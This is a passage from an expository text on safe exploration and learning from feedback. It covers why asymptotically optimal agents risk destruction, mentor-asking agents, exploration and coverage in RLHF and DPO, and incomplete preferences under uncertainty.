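A robot with no one to ask might try to explore so thoroughly that it eventually learns everything that matters. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

They consider agents with a demanding guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a computer program could describe, the gap

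(best possible expected future reward from here) − (the agent's expected future reward from here)

must shrink to zero with probability 1. "From here" makes this weaker than it sounds. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets the condition if it does as well as anyone could at the bottom of that pit.

Even so, such an agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it crosses a bridge ten times and then never crosses it again. We can describe a world that matches all its experience, but in which the eleventh crossing leads to the highest possible reward forever. The agent must also become optimal in that world, so it has to cross there. It cannot tell that world from the real one until it crosses, so it has to cross in the real one too. The same argument applies after any number of crossings.

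If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. With unlimited attempts, its chance of survival is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that couldn't destroy itself whatever it did would have lost most of its other abilities too.

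The theorem assumes that nobody resets the agent after a mistake and that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever. An agent that had found such a heaven could stop exploring. For the three best-known agents with a guarantee of this kind, the result holds even without the "No Heaven" assumption. The result is slightly weaker for agents that become optimal only on average over time, since destruction may remain possible on rare occasions.

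Much of the theory of learning by trial and error avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. Under that assumption no mistake is permanent, so the agent can safely try everything.

An agent can also avoid the danger by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The second action has a 25% chance of giving 1 from the first step and a 50% chance of always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth an average of 0.59 per step, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

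This agent stops for the same reason as Alice in the shop, and it may also miss something good. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and sensibly never tested it, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out.

### Judging imagined behaviour

The theorem is about agents that learn from the consequences of their actions. People learn about many dangers without encountering them, and *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way for a robot to do the same.

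The robot first learns a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions. It uses the model to generate short imagined episodes, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks then learn to predict the labels. The robot generates some episodes because the networks' predictions for them differ and others because they are unlike anything labelled so far. It also generates episodes that the networks rate very highly, which often expose mistakes, and ones they rate very poorly, which supply examples of danger that ordinary behaviour would rarely produce.

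In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a square map while avoiding a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left, far from the trap. Comparison robots that asked only about places they had visited in training did not learn to recognise any of the unsafe positions, and they failed 75% of the time when the researchers later started them in the upper right. The robot that asked about imagined positions learned to recognise every unsafe position without entering one, and it never fell into the trap.

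Reddy and colleagues set up this test so that asking about imagined positions would help. They gave the robot a correct model of movement instead of making it learn one, and it could ask about any point on the map. When they tested the robots from the starting point used in training, asking about real behaviour worked at least as well. A program supplied the labels. In a harder test with a racing game, where the robot learned its model from images, asking about imagined episodes still worked better than asking about real driving. The imagined episodes in that test had to stay realistic, partly because unrealistic ones would have been hard for a person to label.

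*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applied the method in a three-dimensional world, using data only from human contractors. The contractors' safe behaviour supplied the data for the simulator, and they also gave feedback on what the agent should do. The resulting object-collecting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard trial and error. This is a large improvement, but not enough if a single failure would be catastrophic.

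The method depends on a simulator that predicts danger correctly. In the original experiments, the robot gathered data for its model by acting at random, which can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues reply that one model can be reused for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random behaviour. But a simulator trained only on safe driving may be wrong about what happens when a car drives off a cliff. If it shows the car continuing through the air, a person may label that episode harmless.

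The person must also know how good or bad the imagined outcome is. Almost anyone can tell that a car in a ditch is a bad outcome, but Reddy and colleagues accept that people may not be able to judge a long series of drug treatments or the management of a city's public transport.

### Asking a mentor

A robot can also ask what to do before it acts. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. They do not prove that it is safe, because it could still misjudge a situation while acting alone.

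Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received −30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It scored higher than the mentor and higher than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the payoff at each step as the probability of getting through that step safely, and the agent's overall chance of survival as the product of these payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent's total extra risk, compared with that of the mentor it can ask for help, therefore has to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows, not just its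 average risk per step.

The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only what the mentor would do in the situations where it asks, and must apply those answers to others. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds at most L × d to the risk, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant, so the added risk is small when the situations are similar. For example, if the mentor was willing to walk on ice 20 centimetres thick, walking on 19 centimetres should be nearly as safe.

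The agent first predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it acts on its prediction. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions. Better predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be.

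This does not work for every mentor. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 of the groups. If it guesses wrong half the time and each mistake adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues use examples like this to prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

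They also prove that the agent can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. For example, the agent can succeed with a mentor who walks on the ice whenever it is thicker than some fixed amount, provided the thicknesses the agent meets vary enough. The extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor then both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

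A robot can avoid catastrophe by never leaving its charger, so a useful agent must also earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same algorithm can do both. The paper begins with a world in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess which is which, but an agent with a mentor can ask. Over time, its average reward comes to match what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent stuck in a pit that the mentor would have avoided fails this standard.

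The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bounds on the agent's average loss and on how often it asks both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each bound is 3% after a million steps if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10. Reaching 10% when n is 10 would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples would help, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

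The agent must also recognise every unfamiliar situation, which is still an unsolved problem for real systems. In Lavaland, for example, if the labelling software identified lava as a target, the robot would not ask for guidance.

Above all, the mentor must be available and nearly always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use. A safe mentor can still be wrong about some things. If the mentor walks around the pot of gold out of habit, the agent learns to do the same, and because its algorithm doesn't use rewards, it never learns the gold's value. Mentee does see rewards, so it can improve on its mentor, but only if it learns enough about the gold to think it worth a visit.

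Plaut and colleagues also want agents to learn caution without a mentor. They suggest that agents could learn from bad but survivable experiences, as someone might become more careful with food after serious food poisoning. Their model does not yet include this.

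## Answers that a language model never gives and people never judge

Plaut and colleagues describe agents that ask a mentor before they act, whereas developers of language models usually ask people to judge what the model has already written. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens. People can read very few of these, and each judgement has a query cost, so developers ask about a small sample of answers and train a reward model to score the rest.

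### From comparisons to a reward model

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them, which produces the reference model. Next, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to many such choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People don't have to judge the answers in this stage.

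The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns rewards into choice probabilities:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is 1.1 points higher, they choose it 75% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 points to every reward would not change them.

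In the last stage, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because a model that only chases a high score can stop writing sensible text. The best possible model under this penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × e^(r/β),

where a higher β means a stronger penalty. Li and Yan report that the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, were about 0.01 to 0.02.

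### A third answer that nobody compared

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model has three possible answers, A, B and C. A hundred people compare A with B, and 75 choose A. The best-fitting reward for A is then 1.1 points higher than for B. None of the comparisons includes C. The formula gives the same probability to this set of choices whether C's reward is −10, 0 or 10, so the data don't constrain C's reward.

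The reward model still scores C, because it is a neural network that assigns a number to any text. It extrapolates from features that the answers share. Suppose it uses only two features, politeness and detail, and adds up points for each. A and B are equally detailed but A is one unit more polite, so the comparisons imply that a unit of politeness is worth 1.1 points. If C is one unit more polite than A and equally detailed, the network scores it 1.1 points above A. If C is as polite as A but more detailed, the comparisons contain no information about how many points the extra detail is worth, so C's score depends on the network's random starting weights and on how the developer trained it.

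In a reward model, comparisons of answers A and B can also change the score of answer C, whereas Alice learned nothing about one good from tasting another. This helps if the answers are alike in the ways that matter to people. It can also lead to mistakes, as when the robot that had learned to water houseplants watered cacti too.

A small error in C's score can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and β is 0.1. The best model under the penalty gives C 99.7% of the time if the reward model scores C one point above A, but less than once in a million answers if the reward model scores C one point below A.

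In offline RLHF, the developer collects all the comparisons before training, so a score for answer C that is too high or too low goes undetected during training. In online RLHF, the developer keeps collecting comparisons of answers that the updated model gives. This corrects a score that is too high, because people see C and reject it, but not one that is too low, because the model then almost never gives C. The hot stove effect has the same asymmetry.

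### Training directly on the choices

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the choices. For a comparison in which a person preferred A to B, DPO tries to increase

ln[P(A)/P₀(A)] − ln[P(B)/P₀(B)],

where P is an answer's probability in the model being trained and P₀ its probability in the reference model. C does not appear in this expression. Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. A model that gives A 75%, B 5% and C 20% of the time then fits the comparison exactly as well as one that gives A 15%, B 1% and C 84%. In both, A is 15 times as likely as B.

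*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a case in which people compare answers A and B but never judge a third answer, C, which is much worse than both. The trained model fits people's choices between A and B better than the reference model does, yet it mostly gives C. More comparisons of A and B would not help, because the example already assumes enough of them to rule out chance errors.

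DPO can unintentionally make a model more likely to give answers that are missing from its training data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that training can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Since probabilities add up to 1, the difference goes to answers outside the data. If the best answer is among these, it might become more common, but only by accident. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good answer that is missing from the comparisons.

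### One good option among a thousand

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) simulates a learner with 1,000 options, the best of which it rarely chose at first. In each of 5,000 rounds, the learner drew 64 options, formed 32 pairs and used the preference within each pair to update its probabilities. Each option had its own parameter, so the learner could not extrapolate from one to another.

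With ordinary DPO, the learner settled on a worse option. None of its 160,000 comparisons included the best option. As the winners of these comparisons gained probability, the options it had not sampled became even less likely to be sampled.

Li and colleagues then added an exploration bonus to the training objective for options that the reference model rarely gives. In the simplest version, the bonus is minus the average probability that the new model gives to the reference model's answers. If the reference model chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10%, a model that always chooses the first gets a bonus of −0.9, and one that always chooses the second gets −0.1. The learner found the best option with all three versions of the bonus they tested.

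Earlier researchers had proposed bonuses with the same aim. Li and colleagues prove that, in their original mathematical form, these bonuses had no effect on the final model under the usual penalty. Under several other penalties, the bonuses favoured answers that were already common. The versions that worked in practice did so because their approximations departed from the theory.

The toy problem was built to make rare options worth trying. In language, most rare texts are gibberish, so a bonus for rarity could waste many comparisons. In tests on real language models, Li and colleagues used a small bonus and applied it only to rejected answers. The gains were modest. With the usual penalty, one model's answers beat the original model's 80–81% of the time with the bonus and 78% without it. For another model, the figures were 74–75% and 73%.

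The bonus helped more when good answers were rare. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the training problems that a model could solve within two attempts. They trained the model on the remaining 12,000 mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. Given 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 28–29% of the problems in the AIME 2025 competition after training with the bonus, compared with 23% without it.

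A developer can also direct exploration towards informative answers. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) represent each answer by a list of features from the language model's internal activations and track which features past comparisons have tested. Answers that stand out on a rarely tested feature get a larger bonus, much as rarely seen rewards did in Monitored MBIE-EB.

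This method outperformed several existing methods on standard tests. It is also meant to keep a model from abandoning a kind of answer after only a little unfavourable feedback. Its guarantee assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it doesn't cover qualities that the features leave out.

### When the rule is known but the answer is missing

In some tasks, a program can score any answer correctly, but the model never produces the right one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this by changing how likely a model was to give a target answer before training it with rewards.

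In the first task, the model had to produce a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. The researchers trained one version of each model on examples of this line mixed with other film quotes, which made the line more likely. They trained another version to avoid the line and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three in the same way, with a sparse reward given only for answers that contained the whole line. The table shows how often each version produced the line before and after the reward training, based on 10,000 samples.

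| Model | Probability raised | Unchanged | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Reward training worked on a model that initially produced the line in 3.5% of its answers, though it made no visible progress for the first 40 steps. When a model started at 0.5%, training only raised the rate to 10%. Models that never produced the line received no reward, so they had nothing to learn from. The largest unchanged model was among them, so size alone did not help.

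The second task was a competition problem about counting the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The unchanged model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered correctly in 3.9% of 128 attempts. With a sparse reward for the final answer alone, this rose to 10%. The researchers also tried a dense reward, in which a second language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate steps. With this reward, the unchanged model's success rate rose to 92%, slightly above the 87% of the version whose starting probability they had raised.

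A dense reward, which gave Qwen3-1.7B credit for coming close to the exact wording, also raised its success rate on the film quote from 0.5% to nearly 50%. But partial credit can lead a model to keep producing near misses instead of the exact quote. The version with a raised starting probability did worse with this reward than with the sparse one.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough dense reward can teach a model behaviour that had almost no probability at the start. Their results support a weaker claim, because the behaviour had a starting probability of 3.9% or 0.5% in the successful cases. On the mathematics problem, the suppressed version never gave the correct answer, even with the dense reward. But its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it was learning some of the intermediate steps and might have reached the answer with more training.

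In these experiments the rule for scoring answers was known from the start. If a suppressed model had produced the film quote even once, the program would have rewarded it correctly, so only the behaviour was missing. The canteen had the opposite problem with its new curry. It could serve the dish every day without knowing how much diners valued it. An answer that a language model never gives and people never judge has both problems, so someone has to get the model to produce it and then find out how good it is.

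A dense reward is harder to supply when people's preferences are unknown. Clay and colleagues could reward intermediate steps because they had a correct solution that contained them. A reward model can also score partial or unusual answers, but those scores may be extrapolations and could lead the language model towards an answer that people would reject.

Another of their experiments shows that training can make common answers more common even when the rewards contain no information. They gave models random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Common answers receive more of these rewards because they appear more often. The Qwen model, whose common answers were often correct, improved on mathematics tests. OLMo 3's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%.

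### Choosing which answers to ask about

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from each human choice. They used four algorithms to train a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model.

| Algorithm | When it learns from the choices | Which two answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After collecting all of them | Two random answers from the original model |
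| Periodic | Trains afresh after every 25,600 | Two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 | Two random answers from the current model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 | The pair, out of 16 answers from the current model, whose outcome is most uncertain |

The last algorithm needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which assigns a reward to every answer. Each network combines a part that learns from the choices with a random part that never changes. Like the plant-watering robot's networks, they tend to differ most on unfamiliar cases, but this algorithm uses the differences to select what to ask about.

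For each prompt, the algorithm generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. It calculates each network's prediction for every pair and selects the pair with the most varied predictions. If all 100 networks predict that a rater will choose the first answer of a pair 50% of the time, seeing the rater's choice would teach the algorithm little, because the networks already agree. If half of the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the rater's choice is evidence about which half is right.

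One example prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.".

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed algorithm did as well as the offline one with 200,000. Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of this gain, since the other online algorithm also did much better than the offline one. Both online algorithms used a small change to the training rule that kept their performance from collapsing partway through.

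The experiment used a reward model instead of human raters. The reward model was based on a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had learned from real human choices. Asghari and colleagues used a large model so that its choices would be too complex for the smaller one to reproduce easily. But this simulated rater made every choice according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the algorithms also assumed, and it also judged the final results. Real raters differ from one another, get tired and may not follow the formula.

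The algorithm could also request ratings only for answers that the current model was able to produce. When generating answers for the rater, the model picked each token from the five most likely, so it could not produce a good answer that needed the sixth most likely token at any point. If each token of a 100-token answer has an independent 1% chance of falling outside the top five, there is only a 37% chance that the model can generate that answer. Training changes which tokens are in the top five, so an answer can become possible later, but the algorithm explores by choosing what to have rated and doesn't search for such answers.

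Asghari and colleagues also project, from curves fitted to their results, that a million choices with their algorithm would be worth a billion offline choices, a 1,000-fold gain. They had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. If that curve still passed through the same point at 200,000 choices, an exponent 10% smaller would raise the billion to about 2.6 billion, and one 10% larger would lower it to about 460 million.

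### When new comparisons close the gap

Whether a model can learn from its own answers depends on coverage, which is how far the data used for learning include the outcomes that matter later. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often a model gives the desired answers far too rarely:

Cov_N = the probability that a desired answer is at least N times less likely under the model than under the target.

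A lower Cov₁₀₀ is better. Suppose the target always gives the correct answer, while the model gives it 10% of the time for half of the prompts and 0.01% of the time for the other half. These probabilities are 10 and 10,000 times too low. Only the second is more than 100 times too low, so Cov₁₀₀ is 50%. If the model generates 100 answers to each prompt and a program picks the best, it will solve nearly all of the first half but only about 1% of the second. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this method to work. They add that reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, though researchers understand this less well.

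Online training can improve its own coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects each new batch of comparisons from the latest model. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model gives good answers more often, so the next batch is more informative and improves the model again.

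The first batch has to be larger the worse the original model's coverage is. After that, the advantage of online training grows with the accuracy required. To reduce the error to ε, offline training multiplies the size of that first batch by about 1/ε², whereas online training multiplies it by about ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, these factors are 100 and 2.3, and for an error of 0.01 they are 10,000 and 4.6. (Online training also needs some comparisons for accuracy that do not depend on coverage.)

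Online training fails if the first batch contains no information about the good answers, as happened to the suppressed models in the film-quote experiment. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of the comparisons from a set of answers chosen in advance to vary in every relevant feature. In their model, two rounds are enough with this method, no matter how poor the original coverage was. The method requires the developer to know the relevant features and the reward to be a weighted sum of them.

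An exploration bonus also reduces the number of judgements, but it doesn't remove the need for coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish between the answers that people judge and those that the computer generates. Suppose the best model gives a certain answer half of the time and the reference model gives it once in 20,000 attempts, a ratio of 10,000. In the worst case, and with a weak penalty, online training without a bonus needs at least about 10,000 judgements. With a bonus, the number of judgements depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, but not on this ratio. The computer still has to generate about 10,000 answers with any algorithm.

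People can judge fewer answers only if a judgement of one answer gives information about others. Part of the guaranteed bound for one such bonus grows with the square of the number of features. The toy problem had 1,000 options, each with its own parameter, which amounts to 1,000 features, so this part would be a million.

### When the model has to stay close to where it started

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that online training can succeed without an exploration bonus. Their algorithm always uses its current best estimates and compares an answer from the resulting model with one from the reference model. In simulations, it did about as well as more complicated methods that deliberately explore.

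It works because the penalty keeps the model from dropping any answer that the reference model gives. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer's probability stays between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability in the reference model. With β at 1, an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, so it will continue to appear in comparisons even if its score is too low.

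This protection disappears quickly as the penalty weakens. The bound on the algorithm's total loss contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At 0.02, the upper end of the range that Li and Yan report for InstructGPT, it is about 5 × 10²¹. Foster and colleagues derive limits that contain the same exponential, so the two results are compatible, and exploration that is unnecessary under a strong penalty can matter a great deal under a weak one.

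A strong penalty also changes what counts as success. With β at 1, the frequency of an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts can rise to at most 2.7 in a million, however good the answer is. Missing it therefore hardly lowers the algorithm's score, even though a user who would have loved that answer won't see it.

### Comparing the right pair

Even an algorithm with a bonus can waste comparisons, because people judge answers in pairs. Li and Yan give an example with one good answer, worth 1 point, and two bad ones, worth 0. An existing algorithm measures its uncertainty about each answer relative to a fixed reference point, here the good answer. If the first comparison includes only the bad answers, its uncertainty about how they compare with the good one stays high, so it keeps generating them. But it compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty.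 With β at 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds.

The obvious fix, comparing every new answer with one from the reference model, fails if the reference model's answers are very poor. Suppose two new answers are worth 10 and 8 points and the reference answer is worth 0. People would prefer the first to the reference answer 99.995% of the time and the second 99.97% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell which new answer is better. If people compared the two new answers directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time.

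Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous version, and update the reference point in every round. As the model improves, its answers are compared with stronger alternatives, so the comparisons remain informative. Li and Yan prove that this avoids the exponentially long delays. Their proof covers a fixed list of answers to a single prompt, with a separate reward for each answer. The bound on the total loss grows with the square of the length of the list. For the 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, this bound is useless unless the algorithm can extrapolate from the answers that people have judged to those they have not.

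## Whether an untried outcome leaves a preference incomplete

People often rank options they know little about, so never having tried an outcome doesn't by itself leave a preference incomplete. A shopper who has never tasted a fruit may be unable to say whether she prefers it to bread, or she may rank the two anyway, depending on how she deals with what she doesn't know. A reward model can rank any two answers because it gives a score even to an answer that nobody has judged.

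### The completeness axiom

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, defines preferences as complete if any two alternatives are comparable. A person with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good. The standard theory of choice under risk assumes completeness as an axiom. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, notes that Aumann criticised the axiom both as a description of people and as a standard for them.

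If a shopper can't choose between two options, the sweetening test shows whether she finds them equally good or has a gap in her ranking. Any slight improvement to one option would break a tie, so if she still can't choose after the improvement, her ranking has a gap.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio's score would have to equal two different numbers.

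### One fruit, three rankings

Suppose a unit of bread is worth 65 points to the shopper, and a unit of a fruit she has never tried is worth either 80 or 50. For now, we count only the enjoyment she expects today and ignore what she could learn from trying the fruit.

If, like Alice, she gives the higher value a probability of 0.2, she expects 56 points from the fruit, so she prefers bread. If bread were worth 56 points, she would find the two equally good, and even the smallest improvement to either would make her prefer it. Her ranking is therefore complete, although she has never tasted the fruit and may have an undiscovered preference for it.

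Now suppose the shopper can't settle on one probability. Bewley's theory, which first circulated in 1986, gives such a person a whole set of probabilities. She prefers X to Y only if

the expected value of X is higher than that of Y under every probability in the set.

Under a unanimity rule, she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability she considers. If her probabilities for the fruit range from 0.2 to 0.7, its expected value ranges from 56 to 71 points. Bread, at 65 points, is 9 points better at one end of the range and 6 points worse at the other, so she has no preference. Her ranking remains incomplete if the bread is raised to 66 points, because the fruit is still 5 points better at a probability of 0.7. She would prefer bread only if it were worth more than 71 points, and the fruit only if bread were worth less than 56.

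Bewley named the theory after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. One aim was to explain why people who disagree seldom bet with each other. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a new shop survives. One person puts the chance of survival at 0.2 to 0.7, and another at 0.5 to 0.9. The first would sell the ticket only for more than 70 cents, and the second would buy it only for less than 50 cents, so they don't bet.

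Bewley contrasts this theory with a worst-case rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed. Their rule uses the same set of probabilities but values each option at its lowest expected value. The fruit is then worth 56 and the shopper prefers bread, so her ranking is complete again. (This is milder than the caution of the agent with three doors, which would value the fruit at 50.)

A shopper who already has bread keeps it in all three cases. In Bewley's theory this follows from the extra assumption of inertia, under which people stay with the status quo unless they prefer something else. If somebody instead gives her a unit of the fruit and offers to swap it for bread, she accepts with a single probability of 0.2 or with the worst-case rule, but under Bewley's theory she keeps the fruit, even if the bread is worth 66. An observer could therefore look for a gap in her preferences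 by changing what she starts with, though people also hold on to their possessions for other reasons.

### Gaps that remain after tasting

Bewley's shopper can complete her preference by eating the fruit, because she then knows whether it is worth 80 or 50 and can easily compare that value with 65. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) classifies incompleteness like hers as indecisiveness in beliefs and distinguishes it from indecisiveness in tastes, which may remain even with more information about the fruit.

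Suppose she tastes the fruit and finds it worth 80 points for flavour but only 50 for how well it keeps her going until dinner. Bread is worth 65 by both standards. If she has no way to weigh one standard against the other, she still has no preference, and raising the bread to 66 still doesn't give her one. The numbers are the same as before, but 80 and 50 are now facts she knows about the fruit instead of guesses. The people in Kahneman's email, who knew all the facts about two public programmes and still could not rank them, seem to have had incomplete preferences of this kind.

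Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, show how to represent such preferences with a set U of utility functions, one for each standard. For any two lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had suggested something similar in 1944 but did not work it out. Dubra and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, a set of standards like this exists whenever preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. The set is essentially unique. For example, adding a third standard that averages flavour and staying power would not change the preferences, because the average favours any option that both standards favour.

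Aumann looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the person has. The average of the two standards is such a function, but it gives the fruit 65 points, which ranks it below bread worth 66, although the shopper has no preference between them. Someone who had only this function could not tell that the shopper has no preference here. A reward model has the same limitation because it assigns one number to each outcome.

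### How a gap can preserve itself

A shopper could learn what an untried fruit is worth by tasting it once, but her uncertainty about its worth can keep her from doing so. As in Alice's shop, suppose the fruit is on sale in a quarter of all periods, the shopper's income buys three units, a taste takes one unit, and she lives forever. If p is the probability that the fruit is worth 80, her expected loss from tasting it today is 15 − 30p points. She then gains an average of 0.25 × 45 × p = 11.25p points in each later period. With a discount factor of δ, these later gains are together worth 11.25p × δ/(1 − δ).

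If δ is 0.7, tasting is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.27. At a p of 0.2 it is a bad idea, as it was for Alice. At a p of 0.7 it is an excellent one, with an expected gain of 6 points today and another 18.4 later. Her range includes probabilities both above and below 0.27, so she has no preference either way, and by inertia she keeps eating bread. Eating bread teaches her nothing about the fruit, so her range is the same the next time she sees it, and she never tastes it.

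If δ is 0.9, tasting is worthwhile even when p is 0.2, and therefore at every probability in her range. She buys a piece of fruit at the first opportunity, and her preference is no longer incomplete.

With bread as the status quo, only the lowest probability in her range matters, because tasting becomes more attractive as p rises. The table shows how patient she has to be.

| Lowest probability that the fruit is worth 80 | Expected loss from one taste | Expected gain per later period | Lowest discount factor at which she tastes |
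|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 3.38 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 14.7 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Alice was more eager to taste a fruit when its possible values were further apart. Widening the range of probabilities has the opposite effect if it lowers the bottom of the range. Someone who knows almost nothing about the fruit's chances might use a range from 0.01 to 0.99 and would hardly ever try the fruit.

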